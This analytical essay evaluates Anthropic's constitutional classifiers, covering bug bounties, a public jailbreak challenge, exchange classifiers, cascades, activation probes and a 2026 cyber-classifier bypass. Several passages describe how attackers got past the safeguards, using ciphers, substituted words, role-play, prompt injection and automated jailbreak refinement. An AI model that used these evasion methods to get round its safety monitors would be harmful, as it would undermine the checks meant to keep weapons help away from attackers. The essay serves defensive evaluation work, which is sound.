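The comparison is weaker evidence about quality than it looks, because it doesn't show how well a large model would have done if given the whole constitution. The printed instructions tell the model to flag information useful for causing widespread harm with chemical weapons, and any attempt to use a cipher, but they leave out the constitution's long lists of forbidden and allowed subjects. The trained classifiers had much more guidance because they had learned from examples of all those subjects.

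The worked examples narrow that gap, because the researchers took them from the recipe's own training data. In a further experiment, they selected short examples that the instructed model had judged wrongly, half of them harmful and half harmless. The model did better as they added more examples, but it still did not match the smaller trained classifier. Each example also makes the prompt longer, which limits how many a developer can add. The generated data was therefore useful even without training, which gives some support to the idea that it can remain useful after a particular classifier is replaced.

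### New classifiers for the old rules

The chemical-weapons classifiers combined a new method with a new subject, so their results can't separate the effect of the recipe from the effect of the rules. In the closest thing to a direct test, the team used the improved method to train classifiers on the prototype's CBRN constitution, again starting from Haiku. The refusal rate on Claude.ai traffic fell from about 44% to about 1.74%.

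According to the paper's main text, fewer of the sampled bounty queries succeeded against the smaller model than against the prototype, although an appendix reports only that robustness stayed the same. Either way, a smaller model with new weights replaced a larger one without reducing measured safety, and with far fewer refusals. This suggests that the value was not in the trained weights, since discarding them did not make the safeguard worse.

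The replayed attacks are weak evidence of robustness, because an attack that exploits one classifier's weaknesses may not work against another. The prototype had also let through only 0.5% of these queries, which left little room to show an improvement. The drop in refusals is more reliable, because it was measured on real traffic and does not depend on how hard anyone tried to break the system.

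Even the drop in refusals is only partly evidence for new training data, because the team reset the prototype's very strict thresholds at the same time as it expanded the allowed side of the rules. The prototype might have refused far fewer people with looser thresholds alone. Sharma and colleagues do not report that comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain required retraining.

### The public challenge

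In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, one level at a time. Anthropic's companion post reports that 13,960 people tried it between February 3 and 10. The post focuses on the 339 who passed at least one level. Together they held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours, an average of 11 hours each.

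On February 5 Anthropic added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Four entrants passed every level. One of them, a team of two people, used a universal jailbreak. Another had what Anthropic called a borderline case, because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to the last question and substantially alter the prompt for some others. Anthropic decided that the other two entrants' methods did not meet its criteria for a universal jailbreak. It paid the four entrants $55,000 in total.

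No single disguise in the automated tests had obtained answers to all ten questions, and Sharma and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifiers protected against universal jailbreaks. But within days of the paper's release, people had found a strategy that obtained answers to every question in the challenge. Unlike a fixed collection of attacks, people can adapt to the system they are testing. The automated tests make it easy to compare classifiers, but they don't reliably predict what a determined person will manage to do.

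The most successful attacks used ciphers and other encodings to get past the output classifier, and replaced dangerous words with innocent ones, such as "water" for the nerve agent soman. They also used role-play, often set up through the system prompt, and prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that the model is supposed to treat as material. The published instructions for the input classifier mention ciphers, role-play and substituted words by name. Writing these kinds of attack into the rules and generating examples of them had clearly made them harder, since hundreds of people spent a week on the problem and very few succeeded, but it had not stopped them entirely.

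The challenge was closer to realistic conditions than the bounty because it tested a system, built with this method, that raised few false alarms. Its results were also less favorable, since the public found a universal jailbreak within a week, whereas the bounty's participants found none in two months against a system that refused almost half of its traffic. But far more people took part in the challenge, and they spent more than 10,000 hours on it, compared with an estimated 4,720 for the bounty. The two events also used different questions and graders, so the results don't show whether the second system was easier to break.

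Anthropic said it would use the winning attacks to improve later versions. The challenge thus produced the kind of failures the recipe is supposed to correct, but it did not show how quickly Anthropic could correct them.

### A classifier for nuclear weapons

Work on chemical weapons classifiers could draw on a public treaty, but for nuclear weapons, the people who know which questions are dangerous often can't tell a private company why. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a classifier it had built with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear stockpile.

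NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment, then wrote a list of risk indicators to distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency kept the list at a classification level that let it share the contents with Anthropic, whose staff turned it into a classifier. According to Anthropic, working across the differences between a security agency and a company was harder than the technical work.

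This qualifies the claim that a new harm requires only new rules. Even short rules require someone who knows what to put in them. Here, gaining that knowledge took government specialists a year of testing, and no improvement in data generation would have made it unnecessary.

Generated data served a different purpose in the nuclear work, where the NNSA could not reveal classified material and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. Starting from example prompts from the NNSA, Anthropic generated hundreds of test prompts, some worrying and some harmless, and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked whether the scores matched the intended labels, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 prompts.

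The classifier caught 94.8% of the nuclear-weapons prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, and its overall accuracy was 96.2%. If its only errors were the 5.2% of dangerous prompts that it missed, and those made up 3.8% of all the prompts, then about 73% of the prompts were dangerous. With 300 prompts, only about 80 would have been harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3% of harmless nuclear conversations would still have about a one-in-eleven chance of flagging none of those 80. The lack of false alarms is a good sign, but the sample is too small to show that they will be rare.

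It is also uncertain whether Anthropic used the recipe to build the nuclear classifier. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. Anthropic describes them only as test prompts and does not explain how it made the classifier, which could in principle be a language model with good instructions. The project began with written rules, and the team revised the classifier in response to its results. But the only evidence that the team also trained it on examples generated from the rules, the step that distinguishes the recipe from other ways of building a classifier, is one sentence in the Axios report.

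Anthropic also did not report any attempt to get past this classifier with jailbreaks. The scores measure how well it sorts clear examples, which is easier than stopping someone who is trying to evade detection. In one informal check, Anthropic's testers sent dangerous prompts without knowing the classifier was running, and it flagged them.

Anthropic used the classifier to monitor a percentage of Claude's traffic, where conversations were messier than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some people who were only discussing those events. A separate tool that reviews several flagged conversations together correctly identified these as harmless. The NNSA's indicators were meant from the start to allow discussion of nuclear policy, but the generated examples had not captured how people would talk about the subject during a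 crisis.

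## New classifier designs trained on the same kind of data

### Into production with Claude Opus 4

The earliest constitution-trained classifiers guarded test systems and a public demonstration. Anthropic began using the recipe commercially in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In its published Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had committed to matching safeguards to a model's dangerous abilities. The policy required stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company could not rule it out and wanted practice running the safeguards before a model definitely needed them.

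The constitution for this run sorted uses into three groups instead of two. Anthropic added a group between forbidden and clearly permitted uses for those that could be legitimate but also matter to someone making a weapon. A question about growing viruses for vaccine research might belong there. The company generated example prompts and answers for all three groups and trained classifiers to check both sides of the conversation. At first, the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Anthropic said in its announcement that it aimed to stop long chains of help, so it made no special effort to block single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin.

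Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) warns that the production classifiers might be easier to beat than those in the February 2025 challenge, because they were smaller and meant to raise fewer false alarms. The automated tests did not show this weakness. On a set of attacks from earlier bounty testing, the new classifiers blocked 98.3% and an older system blocked 93.1%. But people had devised those attacks against an early version of the classifiers, which probably put the older system at a disadvantage.

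Anthropic planned to retrain the classifiers whenever a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak appeared. It estimated that such a jailbreak would be available on at most 10 to 20% of days. To test retraining, the team split about 16,000 prompts from the 2024 bounty by date. A language model wrote variations on the attacks in the earlier half, and the team trained a new classifier on these variations. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took one to two hours, although deploying it could take days longer.

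These times are impressive for a rerun of the recipe's last steps, but the test was fairly easy because both halves came from the same bounty program. The repair also raised the false alarm rate on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that generating more harmless biology examples would probably fix this, but it did not report trying.

Anthropic's plan allowed weeks or months to address attacks that retraining could not stop. Its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports one such case, a universal jailbreak developed by testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies that test AI systems. The jailbreak led the company to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the one attack. The new designs in *Constitutional Classifiers++*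 address the same kind of weakness. Each earlier classifier judged only one side of the exchange, and attackers had learned to exploit this.

### The exchange classifier

An output classifier can miss harm that only the prompt reveals, so Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with one exchange classifier. It scores the prompt before the protected model starts to answer, then scores each new batch of tokens in the answer together with everything that came before. The system stores the classifier's computations on the prompt and reuses them for each batch instead of reprocessing a long prompt every time.

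The team ran its standard input classifier on both sides of the conversation, so it needed no new training method. It had trained that classifier from Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic data from a CBRN constitution. Running costs rose by half because a Haiku-sized model was now checking the answers instead of a smaller one.

To compare the designs, the researchers again paid outsiders to attack them, this time with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave. Participants found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the old two-part design, and 2 in 226,000 attempts on the exchange classifier. One of those two got answers to all eight questions and took a reported 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 hours for the four attacks that did so on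 the old design.

### The cascade

Nearly all traffic is harmless, so running a capable classifier on every exchange wastes compute. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and passes only the suspicious exchanges to a better one. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra compute but doesn't cause a refusal, so the developer can set the first threshold very low. In this system, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage.

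The researchers trained two new exchange classifiers with their standard pipeline. They built the second-stage classifier from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the first-stage one from an internal model about a third as large. If the small classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange and the large one uses 3, checking 1,000 exchanges with the large classifier alone would take 3,000 units. The two-stage cascade would take 1,300, with 1,000 for the first stage and 300 for the 100 exchanges that reach the second. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

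Overall, the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the first exchange classifier. Most of this saving came from the updated second-stage classifier, which would have cut compute by a factor of three on its own because it used a newer model and more efficient software. Using two stages contributed the remaining factor of about two.

In a cascade, the second stage cannot catch attacks that the first stage misses. To limit such misses, the team set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in its own collection. But an attacker who found a new way past the small first-stage classifier would also bypass the large second-stage one.

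### A probe inside the protected model

The cascade's first stage was still a separate language model that had to process every conversation, even though the protected model had already processed it. For each token, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the model uses to predict the next token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. Building on earlier Anthropic work that reused activations, Cunningham and colleagues trained such a probe on activations from all the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.

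At token *t* the probe produces a raw score, or logit, which the team then averages over a window of *M* tokens:

$$z_t=W^{\top}\psi_t+b,\qquad \bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

Here ψ is the list of activations, *W* is the list of weights, and *b* is a constant. A positive score means that the probe's estimated probability of harm is above 50%. The best window for averaging scores was about 16 tokens long. Averaging prevents one odd token from stopping an answer. For example, if fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the score of 8 alone would give a 99.97% probability of harm, but the average of about −1.4 gives 20%. In live use, the system replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

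The probe also needed a new loss, because each label still covered the whole exchange and ordinary cross-entropy would have pushed up the scores of harmless openings. The new loss gives more weight to the tokens that the probe rates as most harmful:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{t=M}^{T}w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BCE}}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t=\frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'=M}^{T}\exp(\bar z_{t'}/\tau)}$$

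The weights add up to 1. The temperature τ, which the team set to 1, controls how unequal they are. A very high temperature would weight all tokens about equally, and a very low one would put almost all the weight on the highest-scoring token.

The new weights help when, for example, two answers share a harmless opening but only one becomes harmful. Suppose each answer has just two scores, one for the opening and one for the rest. The probe gives the opening −3 in both answers, the harmful continuation 3 and the harmless one −3, as a developer would want. But the harmful answer is labeled harmful from the start, so its opening has a cross-entropy of about 3.05. With equal weights, the loss for that answer would be about 1.55, almost all of it from the opening, and training would push the opening's score up. With the new weights, the opening counts for only 0.25% of the total, and the loss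 drops to about 0.06. The probe can therefore keep scoring the opening as harmless, which is also right for the other answer.

The same formula penalizes false alarms heavily. If the probe scores the opening of a harmless answer at −3 and the rest at 3, the mistaken score of 3 gets 99.75% of the weight, and the loss is about 3.04 instead of the 1.55 that equal weighting would give. This suits the system, because one high score is enough to cut off an answer.

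Cunningham and colleagues tested these choices on about 7,000 exchanges from people whose attacks they had never used for training. Averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and using both worked best. The combination also beat the gradual switch to a running maximum that Sharma and colleagues had used for their output classifier. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded when the probe used activations from every layer, and more succeeded when it used fewer layers. The probe let fewer attacks through than the cascade's small classifier and nearly matched the classifier built from Haiku 4.5.

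The probe needs very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each. The probe performs one multiplication and one addition for each activation, so it needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate language model needs roughly two operations per parameter, so a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion per token, or about 21,000 times as many as the probe.

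The team trained the probe on the same examples it had used for the cascade, and using more than a quarter of them did not improve it. The researchers used a larger constitution-trained classifier's scores as labels, but the pipeline's original labels worked about as well. This bears out the claim by Sharma and colleagues that the same data can train other kinds of safeguard, since the probe has almost nothing in common with the classifiers they built.

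The probe also has drawbacks. It flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, and each new protected model needs a new probe. The attacks in this test were old, and nobody had designed them to fool a probe. Long conversations may be another problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes trained on short texts fail to generalize to long ones, and lists this among the shifts that matter in production. Cunningham and colleagues cut their test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, hardly more than the average prompt in the traffic that Sharma and colleagues had sampled a year earlier.

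### Joining the probe to an external classifier

The final system guards Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe on that model checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to an external classifier trained from Haiku 4.5. The external classifier doesn't simply overrule the probe. The system combines their two scores:

$$z_{\mathrm{final}}=0.55\,z_{\mathrm{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\mathrm{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a mildly suspicious score of 1 and the classifier gives it −4, the final score is −1.25. With a threshold of zero, the user would get an answer.

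Combining scores helps most when two classifiers make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues ranked the test attacks by each classifier's harmfulness score. The probe's ranking agreed less with an external classifier's ranking than two external classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Together, the probe and the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the weights for the combined score using the same attacks they tested it on, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but equal weights did almost as well.

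The saving is also easy to check. If the old two-part design uses 100 units of compute, the first exchange classifier uses 150, and the updated one uses about a third of that, or 50. Running the updated classifier on 5.5% of traffic should use about 2.75 units. The reported figure for the whole system is 3.5.

### How the four systems compare

Cunningham and colleagues summarize the four designs in the table below. The first row is their own version of the 2025 design, with separate input and output classifiers.

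| System | Relative running cost | High-risk vulnerabilities per thousand attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe with external classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost column is the most convincing because the differences are large and follow from how the systems work. The vulnerability rates are weaker evidence because they come from very small counts, although they also appear to improve steadily and suggest that the last system is almost four times as hard to break as the first.

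The Poisson distribution describes how much counts of rare events like these vary by chance. It gives a 95% interval, which is roughly the range of true rates consistent with the observed count.

| System | Protected model | Vulnerabilities found | Attempts | 95% interval per thousand attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 695,000 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
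| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Probe with external classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The average rate over all the attempts, 0.012 per thousand, lies inside all four intervals, so the counts are compatible with the four systems being equally hard to break.

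Overlapping intervals don't prove that the systems are equal, and a direct comparison slightly favors the new designs. At the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts on the final system would have produced between three and four vulnerabilities, and participants found one. If the two systems were equally strong, chance would produce a split at least that favorable to the new one about 15% of the time. Pooling the three new systems gives 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, against 13 in 695,000 for the old design, and chance would produce a split that favorable about 4% or 5% of the time. The pooled result is moderate evidence that checking both sides of the exchange helps, but it provides very little evidence about whether the final system is more robust than the cascade.

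Even these calculations are generous, because they treat attempts as independent trials under the same conditions. One person may send thousands of similar prompts, and may use one good idea to find several vulnerabilities. The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that people spent 1,736 hours attacking the final system. They averaged almost two attempts a minute, which means many of them were probably using scripts. If participants in one test automate more than those in another, the vulnerability rate can fall without the system becoming any safer.

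The conditions also changed. The protected model changed twice, as the table shows, though the researchers argue that the first change matters little because robustness depends mostly on the classifiers. Before testing the cascade, they replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and grading checklists to practice on, and let them query the model without using up credits. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid extra for answers with at least 75% of an unguarded model's detail. These steps should have produced better attacks, which makes the later systems' results more impressive. But the team cut the payment for attacks that answered fewer questions, so participants had less reason to report an attack that worked on six of the eight, which would still have counted as a high-risk vulnerability. Free queries may also have inflated the number of attempts.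 It is hard to say whether the changes overall favor the earlier or later systems.

### The missing universal jailbreak

The headline result for the final system is that no participant found a universal jailbreak, meaning an attack that answered all eight questions. Four people had found one against the old design, in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts against the final system would produce about one on average, and there would be roughly a one-in-three chance of none. The final system may well be stronger, but this result is only weak evidence that it is.

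The cascade gives a more concrete reason for caution. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for it either, in almost three times as many attempts. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's account of earlier work by the government testers describes an automated system that improved a weak attack step by step until it became an effective universal jailbreak.

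A bounty still shows how a system holds up against people like its participants, such as hobbyists and freelancers with some weeks to spare, but it doesn't establish that the system can withstand a well-equipped team. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* says that no red-teamer has yet discovered a universal jailbreak for the final system. Bounty participants didn't find one for the cascade either, but experts did.

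### Where the savings and the fewer refusals came from

According to the same post, the new system refuses 0.05% of harmless queries, 87% less than the original classifiers. The 87% figure is correct, measured from 0.38%. But most of that drop had happened without the new design, so the comparison overstates the design's effect.

With newly set thresholds, Cunningham and colleagues' version of the old design refused 0.073% of production traffic. So about 0.31 of the 0.33 percentage points in the drop from 0.38% to 0.050% came without an exchange classifier, a cascade or a probe. The remaining drop, from 0.073% to 0.050%, cut the refusal rate by about a third. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* supports this reading. It was published before Anthropic had tried the probe system on that model's traffic, and it reports that Anthropic had already cut false positives tenfold since first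 describing the classifiers. A tenfold cut from 0.38% gives 0.038%, which matches the table's figure for the exchange classifier.

The two figures also measure slightly different things. The 0.38% was an increase in the share of conversations refused, while the 0.05% is the share of all queries that the new system flagged in December 2025. A long conversation contains many queries, and a single refusal counts the whole conversation as refused, so a rate per conversation tends to be higher than a rate per query. The new figure also comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifiers score real traffic without blocking it. It includes correct flags, so the flagged queries were not all harmless, although the post implies they were.

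The final system doesn't have the lowest refusal rate of the four. It would refuse about 500 in a million requests, while the cascade would refuse about 360. Anthropic accepted somewhat more refusals in exchange for a system that costs an eighth as much to run. This seems a reasonable trade, though scientists may face a disproportionate share of the extra refusals because the probe tends to flag their questions.

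The claim about cost needs a similar adjustment. Anthropic's post says that the added cost has fallen from 23.7% to roughly 1%. But the first percentage is relative to the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the second assumes the traffic of Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model, so the percentage would have fallen even if the classifier bill had stayed the same. The fall from 100 to 3.5 in the table doesn't have this problem and is enough to show a large saving.

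### What Anthropic kept and what it replaced

Across the four systems, the researchers kept the written rules, the 2025 method of generating data and most of the testing protocol, but the final system uses none of the classifiers they trained for the two-part design. They briefly reused the old input classifier as the exchange classifier, then replaced it with new classifiers trained from Haiku 4.5 and a smaller model.

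This is good evidence that the data-generation method can remain useful after the classifiers are replaced. The method produced usable examples for large and small language models and for a probe, and the researchers didn't have to collect a new training set by hand for any of them. The result is weaker evidence that following the recipe is enough to fix a classifier's failures. The old output classifier couldn't see the user's question. Adding rules and retraining on more examples, as the written 2025 recipe called for, would not have fixed that, so people had to change the design.

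The new designs also went out of date quickly. In an earlier abstract for their conference paper, Cunningham and colleagues described the cascade as their production-grade system and probes as something they had begun to explore. In the version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, they used that description for the system with the probe. In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes against another kind of harm, to flag possible misuse of Claude for cyberattacks while the model was still writing its answer.

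## Retraining the cyber classifier after a bypass in June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, and guarded it with a probe and an external classifier, much like the system that Cunningham and colleagues had built against CBRN weapons. Hacking was one of the new dangers. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted partners, to help them defend important software, and released Fable 5 to everyone else with stricter safeguards.

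When the classifiers flag a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user gets a notice. This makes a false alarm less of a nuisance than a refusal would. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a plain block unless they set up a fallback, according to the models' system card, a safety report (Anthropic, 2026). The safeguards also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities. At launch, Anthropic said they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

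### How closely the cyber classifier follows the recipe

Anthropic says it modeled the cyber safeguards on constitutional classifiers, but it describes the training data differently. According to Anthropic's system card, the team "sourced" harmful cyber exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most. The team then repeatedly added attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model uses software tools on its own, because these make large-scale abuse possible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, a successor released on September 1, repeats this description almost word for word.

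The published recipe includes altering examples, training on them, attacking the resulting classifier and revising it. But Anthropic mentions a constitution only for the same model's biology classifier, not for the cyber classifier. It also doesn't say that a model generated the original cyber examples from written rules. "Sourced" could mean that a model generated them this way, that Anthropic collected real exchanges, or that it paid specialists to write them.

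Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic's written rules sort cyber requests into those that Fable 5 should allow, monitor or block. It is unclear whether those rules were used to generate the training data. The cyber classifier is therefore weak evidence about generating data from a constitution, but it is still a useful test of whether retraining can repair a classifier after someone bypasses it.

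### What testers had found before the release

Fable 5's safeguards did well in most pre-release tests. In a public bug bounty, participants made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic believes took around 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on a single task. However, they were attacking Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards rather than Fable 5, and they couldn't run highly automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

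Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back and try again, got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a significant weakness because some of the tasks were simple and dual-use.

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute had more success, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that got answers to single questions about offensive hacking, including how to find and exploit software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a whole one. Anthropic had said it expected the classifiers to hold up for several days against top experts, not to be perfect. It released Fable 5 while this testing was still under way.

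### The suspension and return

On June 12, three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Amazon researchers had reported a way to prompt Fable 5 that bypassed its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit one. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that this included foreign nationals who worked for Anthropic in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

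Anthropic disagreed with the order but reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behavior the researchers had described. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The safety margin and the grading of jailbreaks

Anthropic's defense of the original classifier depends on the classifier's safety margin. If a classifier blocked only requests that looked clearly dangerous, even a modest disguise could get a dangerous request through.

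Suppose a request for ransomware scores 0.9, and disguising it lowers the score to 0.6. Lowering the blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.4 would stop the disguised request, but it would also block a programmer's harmless request that scored 0.5. The developer blocks requests in this margin, between 0.4 and 0.8, to leave room for the classifier's mistakes, even though most of them are harmless.

Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In the month before launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards, but chose to release the model with broad classifiers and make them more precise later.

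When a classifier has a wide safety margin, some successful attacks do little harm. In what Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak, a request gets past the classifier, but the model's answer is something the developer had blocked only as a precaution. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets the model to do only one specific dangerous thing, such as writing one kind of malicious program. Anthropic considers a universal jailbreak the most serious of the three.

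Anthropic is also drafting a more detailed scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Jailbreaks would be graded on their breadth, how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools, how much work is needed to turn them into an attack, and how easily other people can learn the technique. The grade would determine how the developer responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic says it would start deploying temporary defenses as soon as it confirms the severity.

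A shared scale would be useful because governments and developers have no agreed way to tell an urgent finding from a trivial one. Anthropic also has an interest in a scale that gives heavy weight to comparisons with existing tools. It had just lost the use of its two best models over a jailbreak it considered minor.

### Whether the bypass reached only the margin

Anthropic's main evidence that the bypass was minor is that weaker models could do the same work. In its tests, many less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, also found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of those vulnerabilities. An attacker who only wanted those results would have gained nothing by bypassing Fable 5's classifiers.

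Katie Moussouris, an outside expert who runs the security company Luta Security, also thought the results were harmless. She read a copy of the report that Anthropic had given her and called the episode "the model working as intended" for cyberdefense, according to a passage from The Atlantic that Willison (2026) quotes. She said Anthropic was not paying her.

These are good reasons to think the reported answers did little harm, but we can infer less from them about what else the technique could have achieved. The model behind Fable 5's classifiers is far better at hacking than Haiku 4.5, and someone who can get past them might use the same technique on a harder target. The flaws in the report may have been easy to find, which would explain why every model found them. A more informative test would have applied the technique to tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says the technique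 exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-level models, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

It is also debatable whether the behavior belongs in the margin. Anthropic's explanation lists finding security vulnerabilities as an example of an ambiguous request, which the classifiers should block because it could help either attackers or defenders. The margin is meant for more innocent requests. Anthropic allows that a minor jailbreak may sometimes reach ambiguous behavior, so its label still fits, but the classifier had failed to block something it was meant to block. Moussouris was right that the model had done ordinary defensive work, but Anthropic had chosen to block some work of that kind.

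Anthropic also said on June 30 that the jailbreaks of Fable 5 reported by then were minor. That is hard to reconcile with the UK testers sometimes having got the model to take several steps of a malicious task. Anthropic may have meant only jailbreaks reported after the release.

### What retraining bought and what it cost

The new classifier blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that in the remaining cases the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. This limit matters because attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

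The retrained classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Looking for security flaws and looking for ordinary bugs both involve reading code for mistakes, so a classifier trained to block more of the security work is likely to block some ordinary debugging too. Users had complained that Fable 5 was too restrictive before the change, and Anthropic cited those complaints in its statement on the suspension as a sign of how strong the safeguards were.

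Anthropic doesn't say how many more harmless requests the new classifier flags, and it hasn't reported how the two classifiers compare at the same false-alarm rate. It is therefore unclear whether retraining worked better than lowering the old classifier's threshold would have.

A developer under pressure to get a model back online might reasonably accept the extra false alarms and reduce them later. Fallback also limited the harm to users, since many who were wrongly blocked still got an answer from Opus 4.8. But the episode is only weak evidence that retraining can fix a classifier without making it worse in some other way.

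### Whether the repair was general

A classifier can learn to recognize one technique without getting better at recognizing others. The 99% figure covers only the technique in the Amazon report, and Anthropic doesn't say how many variations it tried or whether any differed from the examples used in retraining. Its 2025 test of retraining was more informative on this point because it left the later attacks out of the retraining data.

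Testers already knew of other ways around the launch safeguards. Before the release, the security firm Trajectory Labs had used a jailbreak to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser, though it needed five days to adapt its method to the final safeguards. It also spent about five days on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique the UK institute had developed in February (CNAS 2026), and found no universal jailbreak but got some answers to single questions. Both tests used Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Anthropic didn't say in its redeployment post whether the new classifier stopped these attacks or the one the UK testers had found.

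CNAS, a US think tank, observes that people kept finding non-universal jailbreaks even as Anthropic's defenses improved. If each new jailbreak requires a classifier that blocks more ordinary programming, false alarms could eventually make the model useless for programmers.

The best independent evidence about the repair comes from the US government's CAISI, which tested both the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", which The Record, a cybersecurity news site, describes as an endorsement of the result. CAISI's opinion deserves some weight because its earlier work with Anthropic uncovered serious weaknesses.

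However, the praise covers both the old and new safeguards, so it doesn't show how much retraining improved them. The Amazon researchers got around the old safeguards, even if those were already extraordinarily strong. Anthropic doesn't say how CAISI ran its tests, how long they took or which attacks succeeded.

CAISI is also part of the Commerce Department. The department's secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. By then both sides wanted the dispute settled. The verdict may still be right, but a published test with numbers would be much more convincing.

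### How Anthropic revised the classifier again

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic changed its rules to let all users look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form programmers write, as it had already done with Claude Opus 5. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form computers run. Defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version, so Anthropic tries to use this difference to separate the two groups.

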